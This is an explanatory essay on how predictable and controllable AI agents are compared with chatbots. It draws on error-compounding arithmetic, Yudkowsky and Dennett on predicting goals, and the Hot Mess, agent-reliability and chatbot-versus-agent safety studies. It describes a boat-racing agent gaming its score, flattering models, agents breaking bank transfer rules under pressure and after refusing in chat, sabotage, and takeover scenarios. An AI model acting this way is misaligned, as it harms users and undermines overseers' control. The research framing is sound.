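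Engineers are used to considering a system's surroundings, and they need to do so for non-agentic systems as well as agents. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it needs limits on how hard it can push, because the residents are frail and may move unexpectedly. In a factory the most important safeguard may be a way to disable it before maintenance starts. Systems that only make predictions have the same problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* cites a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but performed much worse in hospitals. Agents have an additional difficulty because their own actions help determine which inputs they will meet.

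### Counting the paths

If an agent has three options at each of 20 steps, it can take 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different paths. A reviewer checking one path per second nonstop would need about 110 years to get through them all.

This figure exaggerates the difficulty of prediction if some paths are much more likely than others. An agent that chooses at random has one chance in 3.5 billion of taking any particular path. An agent that takes the most likely option 99 percent of the time at each step has just as many possible paths, but a reviewer who predicts that option every time will get the entire path right 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). Different paths may also lead to the same result. Researchers have to measure how much real agents vary, because the number of possible paths doesn't determine it.

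A chatbot's possible outputs also branch. With three plausible words at each of 20 positions, it could write 3.5 billion different sentences. But the user reads the finished sentence before acting on it, so they only have to judge one. An agent's supervisor can also wait and review the one path the agent took, but by then the agent has already acted.

### How errors accumulate and how feedback repairs them

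Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step. The chance that it completes 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Now suppose that the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten. The chance of an unrepaired error falls to 0.1 percent per step, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises to about 90 percent. In general,

chance of a run with no unrepaired errors = (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

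where *p* is the chance of an error at each step, *c* is the share of errors that the agent repairs, and *n* is the number of steps.

| Steps | No repair | Nine errors in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairing nine errors in ten lets the agent run ten times as long at the same risk, but by 1,000 steps the chance of success is back to 37 percent.

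An agent can repair errors because it works in a loop. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the mistake, while a chatbot that writes the same program without running it can't find out that it failed. Minai calls the way classic language models produce text "ballistic", like a shell that can't be steered after firing. An agent can adjust as it works, which for many tasks makes it more reliable than a system that has to get everything right the first time.

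Feedback helps only when it reveals an error in time to correct it. A program with a bug usually produces an error message, but an email to the wrong customer looks like an email to the right one, and the agent cannot unsend it after discovering the mistake.

Feedback also corrects the agent towards whatever the feedback measures, which may not be what people want. Clark recalls an agent that he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016, which had learned to play a boat-racing game from the score. Instead of finishing the race, it repeatedly drove in circles through a high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire. It kept circling because the feedback worked well, and better feedback of the same kind would only have made it circle more reliably.

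### When errors are not independent

The 37 percent figure assumes that errors are independent, so each step has a 1 percent chance of error whatever happens at the others. But real errors often share a cause. An agent might misunderstand its instructions in one run out of 100, get every step of that run wrong, and make no errors in the other 99. Its average error rate would still be 1 percent per step, but 99 percent of its runs would be error-free. Someone who knew only the average could not tell whether to expect rare runs that fail completely or frequent small mistakes.

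One error can also cause others. If an agent writes the wrong date in its notes, it may then book a flight, hotel and taxi for that date. These later errors make failed runs worse, but they do not change the chance of an error-free run, because they occur only in runs that already contain a mistake.

Repairs may not be independent either. If two checkers each catch nine errors in ten independently, only one error in 100 gets past both. If they miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through. McDermid and colleagues describe how safety engineers look for "common mode" failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. A model that reviews its own work, or the work of a copy of itself, is an obvious candidate for this kind of failure.

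This weakens a commenter's suggestion on the high-reliability post. The commenter argued that if 99.9 percent of the AIs in a datacentre were aligned, people could treat the rest as a familiar problem of building reliable systems from unreliable parts. That works when the parts fail independently, but copies of one model may all fail on the same unusual input.

The error rate can also change with circumstances. Another commenter proposed making a single model call 99.99 percent reliable at a narrow task. At that rate, a run of 1,000 independent calls would be error-free about 90 percent of the time, even if no errors were corrected. The post's author replied that a car might be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain.

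### A fixed model with a growing history

In many current agents, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) stay fixed throughout a long run, while the history grows, so the same *f* receives a different input at every step. The growth metaphor seems to fit an agent whose behaviour drifts over such a run, but in these agents it describes the history rather than the model.

Suppose a coding agent's instructions forbid it to edit a certain folder. After three hours, its prompt contains the output of hundreds of commands, and the harness shortens the early part to make room. If the shortened version leaves out the ban, the agent may edit the folder. The user would reasonably say that the agent had changed, even though the model is the same as before.

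Testing the model on short prompts would miss an error rate that rises over a long run. If the chance of an error rose steadily from 1 percent at the first step to 3 percent at the hundredth, the chance of an error-free run would be about 13 percent. A tester who looked only at the first few steps would assume the rate stayed near 1 percent and expect about 37 percent.

This kind of change is easier to reverse than growth. A user can start a new run with the original prompt, and people can read, edit or delete the history. The change becomes more like growth if the harness saves notes from one run to the next, or if developers keep training the model on what happened in its runs.

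Some writers expect future systems to change more deeply. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that there is a substantial probability that the aims of an artificial general intelligence would change during its lifetime. Developers would then need to guide how those aims develop, instead of choosing the right ones at the start. *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to parenting and marriage, which people have to keep working at. Both arguments are strongest for systems that continue learning after release. For an agent with fixed weights, most of the ongoing work is managing its history and environment.

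### A recommender that changes its users

A recommender system is non-agentic because it suggests videos, articles or products but does not watch or buy them itself. But its suggestions may change what the user likes, much as a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Its next suggestions depend on what the user chose last time, so the system and the user form a closed loop, with the user as the environment.

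Comparing a recommender system to a built structure or to a process of change doesn't work well. An engineer could inspect the ranking formula as thoroughly as a bridge and learn nothing about how users will respond to it. The recommender is also unlike a growing organism, because its users change while its formula may always stay the same.

There is good evidence that AI systems can affect people in this way without acting for themselves, though it comes from chatbots. Clark summarises a study in which researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon compared 11 models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality.

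Those ratings can complete the loop. If developers train a model on what users like, users who prefer flattery will get more of it. The *Category Mistake* post cites an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. Positive feedback from users had made the model overly flattering, without the model having to take any action of its own.

Putting a person in the loop is therefore not always a safeguard, because in these cases the system affects the judgement that the person would use to check it. The company can switch off a recommender or withdraw a chatbot at once, but it cannot easily undo the change in its users, so even a non-agentic system that is easy to stop can be hard to control in this respect.

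### Where the contrast misleads

Built structures are also part of processes. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 because its twisting changed the airflow around it, which made it twist more. Engineers now study how a bridge and the wind will affect each other before they build it. The bridge metaphor is misleading only if readers take it to mean that engineers can ignore the wind.

People can also know some limits on what an agent can do without predicting its path. If the harness blocks any payment over £100, none of the 3.5 billion paths contains a payment of £101. Another commenter on the high-reliability post recommended this approach of specifying the outcomes that must not happen instead of everything the system should do. It requires care, because an agent could still make fifty payments of £99. The post's author expects a very capable AI to find gaps like this in any list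 of prohibitions, however long.

*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes going further, with an "Engineer AI" that designs each device together with a theory of how it works, which people can use to certify the device before using it. The paper acknowledges that any such proof depends on a model of the world. For an agent, the proof needs an accurate description of *E* as well as *f*, and a warehouse is easier to describe accurately than the internet.

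Process metaphors can make control sound more hopeless than it is. Mechanize pictures history as a stream and argues that barriers placed in it would only delay the inevitable. Even if that is true of history, it is not true of a running agent, because the harness can pause the loop at any step and hand control to a person. The metaphors do correctly imply that inspecting a model before use is not enough to determine how an agent will behave. The loop adds most to the difficulty of prediction and control when the environment is hard to copy, small differences grow, and errors go unnoticed until it is too late to repair them. A coding agent on a sealed test machine meets few of those conditions, while one that negotiates with strangers by email may meet them all.

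## Predicting an agent's actions and predicting its results

An observer can predict what an agent will achieve without being able to predict what it will do. Agency can lower action predictability while raising outcome predictability, because adapting to circumstances makes an agent's steps hard to foresee but may also help it reach its goal more often.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives two examples of predicting a result without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. In the first, Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster called Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in a given position he would guess the same move for either man. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only the probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won. In the second, a friend drives Yudkowsky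 to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that the car will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived on the other side of the city.

If a driver taking a passenger to the airport follows a printed list of turns, the passenger can predict every turn from a copy of the list, but one closed road is enough to make them miss the flight. A friend who wanted to get the passenger there on time would drive around the closure, so the passenger could predict the arrival but not the turns.

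In symbols, let *τ* be a trajectory and *g*(*τ*) the result it leads to. Then

*P*(result *r*) = the sum of *P*(*τ*) over every trajectory *τ* for which *g*(*τ*) = *r*

An agent may be almost certain to reach a result even though each trajectory leading to it has a tiny probability. This is partly trivial, because a result is a coarser description than a path and so is at least as easy to predict for any system. Nobody can predict the order of heads and tails in a thousand coin flips, but there will almost certainly be between 450 and 550 heads. The more interesting claim is that as an agent gets better at reaching a goal, observers become less sure of its steps and more sure of its result.

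### Why a stronger player is harder to follow and easier to bet on

Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor rejected Vinge's story about the first human with amplified intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

If someone could predict every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make, they could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, limits this claim to prediction without a machine's help. A person with a second copy of Deep Blue could run it to find out the move. Testers can also run a second copy of a language-model agent, but the copy may act differently because of chance or changes in its environment.

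A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* supports the claim about results. On each turn, Deep Blue's opponent assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. On any single turn, the opponent's predictions are the same for both programs, yet the opponent expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

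A surprising move also suggests opposite things about the two systems' chances of winning. If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the opponent could see, and the opponent should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. The probabilities of the individual moves therefore leave out the opponent's knowledge that Deep Blue picks moves because they lead to a win.

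A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and that doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another commenter replied that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could predict that the ball reaches the bottom without mentioning any goal. But knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he wins.

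The reply is right about the difference, but the objection still matters for comparing systems. Systems that aren't agents can also have predictable results, as a pinball table does because of its shape and a calculator does because of its design. Agency makes the most difference where conditions vary too much for any fixed procedure to work, as in city driving. It makes no difference in noughts and crosses, where ordinary players already know the best moves, so a superhuman player could not surprise them.

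### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An observer taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics to trace electrical energy through the machine, which would work in principle but take a hopeless amount of labour. An observer taking the design stance follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as designed. An observer taking the intentional stance considers the machine's goals and the information it has, then predicts that it will make the most rational move.

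By 1971 the best chess programs were so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves from their design. Players predicted a program's moves better by treating it like an intelligent human opponent. Dennett thought they could do this without settling whether the machine really had beliefs and desires, since the predictions would be the same either way.

Dennett (1981) says in *True Believers* that the intentional stance rarely identifies an exact action, but it does narrow the options. A typical chess position offers many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them. An observer using the stance cannot predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but can predict confidently that the trader will not buy shares in utilities today.

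His best example is a contest between an ordinary person and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. Both listen as Mrs Gardner learns by phone that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The person predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The person's success looks like magic to the Martian, who reaches the same prediction only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

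Predicting a language-model agent requires a mixture of stances. An engineer can read the harness's code and predict from its design what it will do with a tool call. Nobody can predict the model this way, because no one wrote its weights as instructions. A user who hands an agent a task therefore relies on the intentional stance, as they would with a new colleague. So does a user who asks a chatbot a hard question, so the need for this stance comes from the model's complexity and does not distinguish agents from non-agentic systems.

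Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". The observer may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, several moves may be equally good, and the observer may be worse than the machine at finding the best move. This last problem grows as the machine improves, because Dennett's player predicts an action by working out what would be rational. Yudkowsky's passenger avoids it by predicting only the arrival, which becomes easier to predict with a better driver.

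Both methods fail when the system stops behaving rationally. Dennett compared interpreting such a system to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. There may be no fact about which goal a confused agent is pursuing, in which case we cannot use a goal to predict its result.

### Whether the goal is the one people think it is

Yudkowsky mainly needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and that the friend plans well enough and knows the city well enough to get him there. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, the turns would look just as unpredictable, and the friend's skill would make a missed flight more likely. A competent agent with an unexpected goal reliably brings about a result that the observer did not predict.

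Chess programs easily meet the first condition because the programmers wrote the goal themselves. Language-model agents meet it less well because training gives them tendencies that the prompt does not show. OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which circled for points instead of finishing the race, shows that people can misjudge an agent's goal even when it is a simple score. Anyone who assumed that the agent was trying to win the race would have predicted the wrong result in every run. After watching a few runs, they would have understood its goal and could have predicted the circling very well, so the remedy in this case was to observe the agent before relying on it.

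An observer who does not know an agent's goal can still predict some things about it. Arbital gives the example of finding a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables. The finder could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, an observer might expect an agent to seek access to the files its task requires, since nearly any goal would call for such access. These are predictions about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with other goals. They reveal little about the final outcome the agent will bring about. The arguments about power-seeking rest on the same reasoning.

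Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict its side effects. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* makes this point about superintelligence, but it also applies to the drive to the airport. The passenger who correctly predicts the arrival may not predict that the friend will jump a red light on the way. The goal covers one feature of the final state of the world, and the agent can leave everything else in any condition that doesn't interfere with it.

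If a system can take only a limited range of actions, its users can rule out many side effects without knowing its goals. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a novice cannot imagine everything that a powerful chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The program can only output moves. Users have no such assurance about an agent that can run any command on a computer, even if it is a much weaker planner.

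### Consistent errors and scattered errors

The second condition is competence. An agent may have the goal that people expect and still fail to reach it because it does something different and useless each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They asked whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

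Their method borrows a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

The measure runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and the error is the average squared distance from 10.

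| Model's answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two models have the same error, but an observer could predict the first model's answer exactly and would have to guess the second's.

For multiple-choice questions, whose answers are not numbers, the researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to each option. They measured how far one set of probabilities was from another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bias is the divergence between the correct answer and the model's average probabilities, and variance is the average divergence between that average and the individual runs. Two other ways of splitting the error into bias and variance gave similar results.

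Statisticians usually estimate variance by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and asked it the same question again, collecting at least 30 samples per question in nearly all their tests. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they combined ten different sets of worked examples with three samples for each. They used several kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
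- SWE-bench, in which a coding agent fixes real software problems and automatic tests check its work;
- questions about advanced AI risks, such as whether the model would accept being switched off, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form;
- an artificial task in which small models learned to imitate a program moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All four came out in 2025, and companies have since released much stronger models.

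### Longer runs, larger models and repeated attempts

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning on the question sets, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench. o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest there and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On one open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

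Models reason for longer on harder questions, so this pattern might only show that they are less consistent on those questions. To check, the researchers split each question's samples at the median length. The longer half was substantially more incoherent on both GPQA and SWE-bench, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Difficulty cannot explain that difference, because both halves came from the same question. But length may not be the cause either, since a run may become long because something has already gone wrong, as when a coding agent makes a bad edit and spends another 20 actions trying to undo it.

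By contrast, deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget improved performance. It also slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign, but telling a model to think less would not necessarily make it more consistent.

Larger models were sometimes more incoherent and sometimes less. In the Qwen3 family, the larger models were more coherent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In the artificial task, larger models reduced bias much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. In a survey in the paper, one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as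 more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, so it is weak evidence about how a model will behave.

Averaging several attempts reduced variance but not bias, as statistical theory predicts. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32, and variance was inversely proportional to group size. If the third model in the table answered four times and reported the average, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2, but its average answer would still be 12.

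Averaging is much easier for a system that only answers questions. A user can ask a chatbot the same thing ten times and compare the answers. An agent's attempts can have real effects, such as sending an email, and Hägele and colleagues note that people usually cannot reset the world between attempts. A harness could still collect several proposed actions and run only the most common one, or run the agent several times in a copy of the environment. Both methods take extra time and computing, and the second needs a good copy.

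The clearest difference between agents and non-agentic systems in the study is that people lose an easy way of correcting incoherence when the system is an agent. The rise in incoherence is not specific to agents, because it also appeared when models only reasoned about multiple-choice questions.

### Incoherence and danger

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a harmful goal. If so, some of the most severe predictions are less likely to come true, because an AI would have to stick to a plan for a long time to take control from people. Their evidence makes this conclusion somewhat more plausible, but it is easy to mistake error-incoherence for a measure of danger.

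Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as models get safer. Suppose one model has an error of 10, of which 2 is variance, and its successor has an error of 2, of which 1 is variance. Error-incoherence rises from 20 to 50 percent, even though the successor's errors are smaller and vary less.

A high figure also does not rule out harmful goals. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its runs, and score a harmful run as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The target is 0 and the average is *p*, so

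bias² = *p*², variance = *p*(1 − *p*), error = *p*

and error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. If the agent causes harm in 2 percent of runs, its error-incoherence is 98 percent. An agent that skilfully sabotaged one run in 50 would get the same score as one that made a careless slip in one run in 50. The measure shows how often the harm happens on a given task, but someone would have to read the runs to find out whether it was purposeful.

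The choice of tasks also matters. The researchers chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They split bias into two parts, the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. The boat-racing agent's circling was an error of the second kind. The researchers expect the second part to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, because better training reduces the other errors but not that one.

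There is also a theoretical argument for expecting incoherence. A language model moves through a vast space of possible states, and almost none of the systems that could do so would consistently pursue a fixed goal. That is true, but almost none of them would write working software either, and developers have trained models to do that. How coherent agents become will depend on what developers train for, and developers have a commercial reason to train agents that stick to their task.

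Consistent and scattered errors call for different precautions. Once an agent's operators have noticed a consistent error, they can predict it and guard against it. Scattered errors are harder to anticipate, but a second attempt often succeeds, and checking each run can catch many of them. A coherent agent with a harmful goal would be far more dangerous than an erratic one, even though its results would be highly predictable to anyone who knew the goal.

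### Running the same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) directly measured consistency in agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

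They drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries for twelve metrics, which they grouped into four dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs match? | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; use of resources |
| Robustness | Does performance survive small changes? | Faulty tools; altered environment; reworded request |
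| Predictability | Does the agent know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often, and how badly, does it break rules? | Compliance; severity of harm |

Each agent attempted each task five times. Outcome consistency measures whether it succeeds or fails at the same tasks each time. If *p* is the share of successful runs on one task, the agent's score for that task is

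(2*p* − 1)²

and its overall score is the average across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

For example, suppose two agents attempt five tasks, five times each, and both succeed in 15 of their 25 runs, or 60 percent. Agent A succeeds every time on three tasks and fails every time on the other two, so its consistency is 1. Agent B succeeds three times out of five on every task, so *p* is 0.6 and its consistency is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. A manager could give Agent A the three tasks it can do and keep the other two for a person, but could not tell which of Agent B's runs to trust.

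Five runs give only a rough estimate. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each run of every task would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes all have the same result. A low score is therefore a reliable sign of inconsistency, but small differences between agents are not very informative.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. The researchers asked each agent to rate how likely it was to have succeeded, grouped runs with similar ratings, and compared each group's average rating with its success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. If Agent B rated every run at 90 percent and succeeded in 60 percent of them, its calibration would be 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

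If it rated every run at 60 percent instead, its calibration would be perfect, but the ratings would not help anyone pick out the bad runs. Discrimination is a separate measure of how well the ratings distinguish good runs from bad ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore use "predictability" to mean how well an agent recognizes its own likely failures. This is narrower than an observer's ability to predict what the agent will do, since an agent could score well while taking a different route every time. The agents also rated their confidence only after finishing the task, when a customer-service agent would already have issued the refund. A warning at that point helps someone decide what to check, but it comes too late to stop the action.

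### How reliability has changed

Over two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Their reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they could not rule out other explanations.

Outcome consistency remained low for every model, so agents often failed at a task they had solved on another attempt. They tended to take similar types of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, the time and computing each task took also varied widely from run to run. These results only partly fit the airport example. Different routes would be harmless if the agents always completed the task, but their success also varied between runs.

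Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers think larger models may be able to solve a problem in more ways, and so vary more in which one they use. This finding and the mixed results in the Hot Mess study are reasons not to assume that more capable models will be more consistent.

Other metrics looked better. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, though many succeeded less often when a request was reworded. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Their most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much.

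Some of the inconsistency came from rounding. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy the servers are and how they schedule calculations, and a small difference early in a run can lead to a different action. Results therefore varied even when the researchers turned off the random choice of words, which should make a model repeat itself exactly. Models that reason before answering do not offer this option, so the researchers left them on their default settings.

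The study tested every model as an agent, in a single harness for each benchmark, with no non-agentic comparison. The results therefore cannot show whether the agent loop made the models less consistent or whether they would have been just as inconsistent when answering questions without it.

### Inconsistency without agency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides something closer to a baseline. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Models answer in a single turn, and the Google researchers excluded agents so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or harness.

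The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variations. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the top five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variations, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. The best of them reached 92.4 percent. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some weaker models did far worse. Across all 18, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

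Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The failure rate is also higher than it would be for easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results may not apply to an agent that works mostly with text.

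Still, the exam shows that current models are inconsistent even without a loop, tools or a long task. An agent built on one of them starts with that inconsistency, which has more chances to affect the result over many steps. Subtracting the exam's figures from those for GAIA or τ-bench would not isolate the effect of agency, because the studies used different tasks and scoring, and mostly different models. A proper comparison would give one model the same problem as a chat question and as an agent task, because its answers in a chat may poorly predict what it does as an agent.

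### Reliable averages and rare events

Waymo's driverless cars are a real-world version of the drive to the airport. Passengers cannot predict when the car will change lanes, but they can be fairly sure that it will take them where they asked to go. The fleet's overall safety record is also predictable. Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

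A car in a fleet with a good average safety record can still behave strangely. Suppose a driverless car enters a stretch of freeway closed for construction, then tries to get around the police cars holding back traffic. If nobody is hurt, the incident will not be counted among the injury crashes.

An average over millions of miles is stable because it mostly reflects ordinary driving, and a few strange incidents barely change it. It therefore contains little information about those incidents, and it may not hold for one type of road on one unusual night. Knowing that the car will try to reach its destination helps predict where it will go, but is little help in predicting how it will respond to a line of police cars in the way.

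Rare events also become frequent when a system is used often enough. If a fleet gives half a million rides a week, a mistake that happens once in a million rides will happen about every two weeks, although hardly any passenger will ever see it. The mistakes may cluster too, because cars that run similar software can all misread the same road closure.

Tests of agents have the same problem, with far less data. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A company that ran an agent 300 times without a serious failure could therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 percent. If its customers ran the agent 10,000 times a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly a hundred serious failures daily.

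## The same model tested as a chatbot and as an agent

The most direct way to separate the effects of agency and capability is to test the same model on the same requests, once as a chatbot and once as an agent. Most of these tests measure whether a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation still refuses when it has tools that could carry it out. This matters for controllability because developers rely on training models to refuse, and have mostly checked in chat whether that training worked.

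Testing the same model as a chatbot and as an agent changes more than its ability to act. The harness adds descriptions of the tools to the prompt, often with instructions to use them, and researchers have to score a tool call differently from a sentence. Some tests separate these changes better than others.

### A bank with a $1,000 limit

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley asked two models to handle transfers in a simulated bank. The models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. Most requests put some pressure on the model, for example by describing an emergency, but none was an attack.

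Each model received 50 requests of each kind in three set-ups, for 1,500 runs in total. In one set-up the model had no tools and could only reply. In the other two it had a transfer tool, and the bank let forbidden transfers through in the "Soft World" but blocked them in the "Hard World". The table shows how often each model attempted or made a forbidden transfer with the tool, and how often it gave rule-breaking advice without it.

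| Kind of request | Llama, forbidden transfers | Llama, bad advice | Mistral, forbidden transfers | Mistral, bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | 0% | None reported |
| Ambiguity: calls the transfer an internal adjustment | 85% | 0% | 76% | None reported |
| Complexity: needs arithmetic first | 82% | 0% | 57% | 18% |
| Authority: claims an administrator's override | 44% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
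| Utility: describes an emergency | 12% | 0% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues contrast violation rates of up to 85 percent for the agents with zero for the chatbots. The design guaranteed the zero, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. They also write in the abstract that both models showed "perfect compliance" without tools, but Mistral without tools gave bad advice in 18 percent of two kinds of run.

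A fairer comparison is between the chatbot's bad advice and the agent's forbidden transfers. Llama gave no bad advice as a chatbot but made forbidden transfers in 12 to 85 percent of runs as an agent. Mistral's rate rose from 18 percent as a chatbot to 57 percent as an agent when the request needed arithmetic, but was 18 percent in both roles when the request involved an emergency.

The researchers also argue that blocking hides unsafe behaviour. They report that on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 percent of cases and completed them in 41 percent, and conclude that enforcement stopped nearly half of the attempts. However, they measured completed transfers in the Soft World, where the bank blocked nothing. The lower figure may come from using a different denominator, since 41 violations are 82 percent of the 50 Soft World runs and 41 percent of all 100 runs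 with tools. Counting blocked attempts still makes sense, because an agent that keeps trying to break a rule will succeed if the block ever fails.

### Requests that models refuse in chat

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoided the guaranteed zero by starting from refusals. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a second message to a model with tools, this one adding the kind of pressure people use to get around safety training. They checked automatically for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information.

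Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests in chat. When it has tools, it makes unsafe calls on 15 of those 60 requests and on 20 of the other 40. Its overall rate of unsafe calls is 35 percent, but its conditioned divergence is 15/60, or 25 percent. The other 20 unsafe calls do not count toward the divergence because the model did not refuse those requests in chat.

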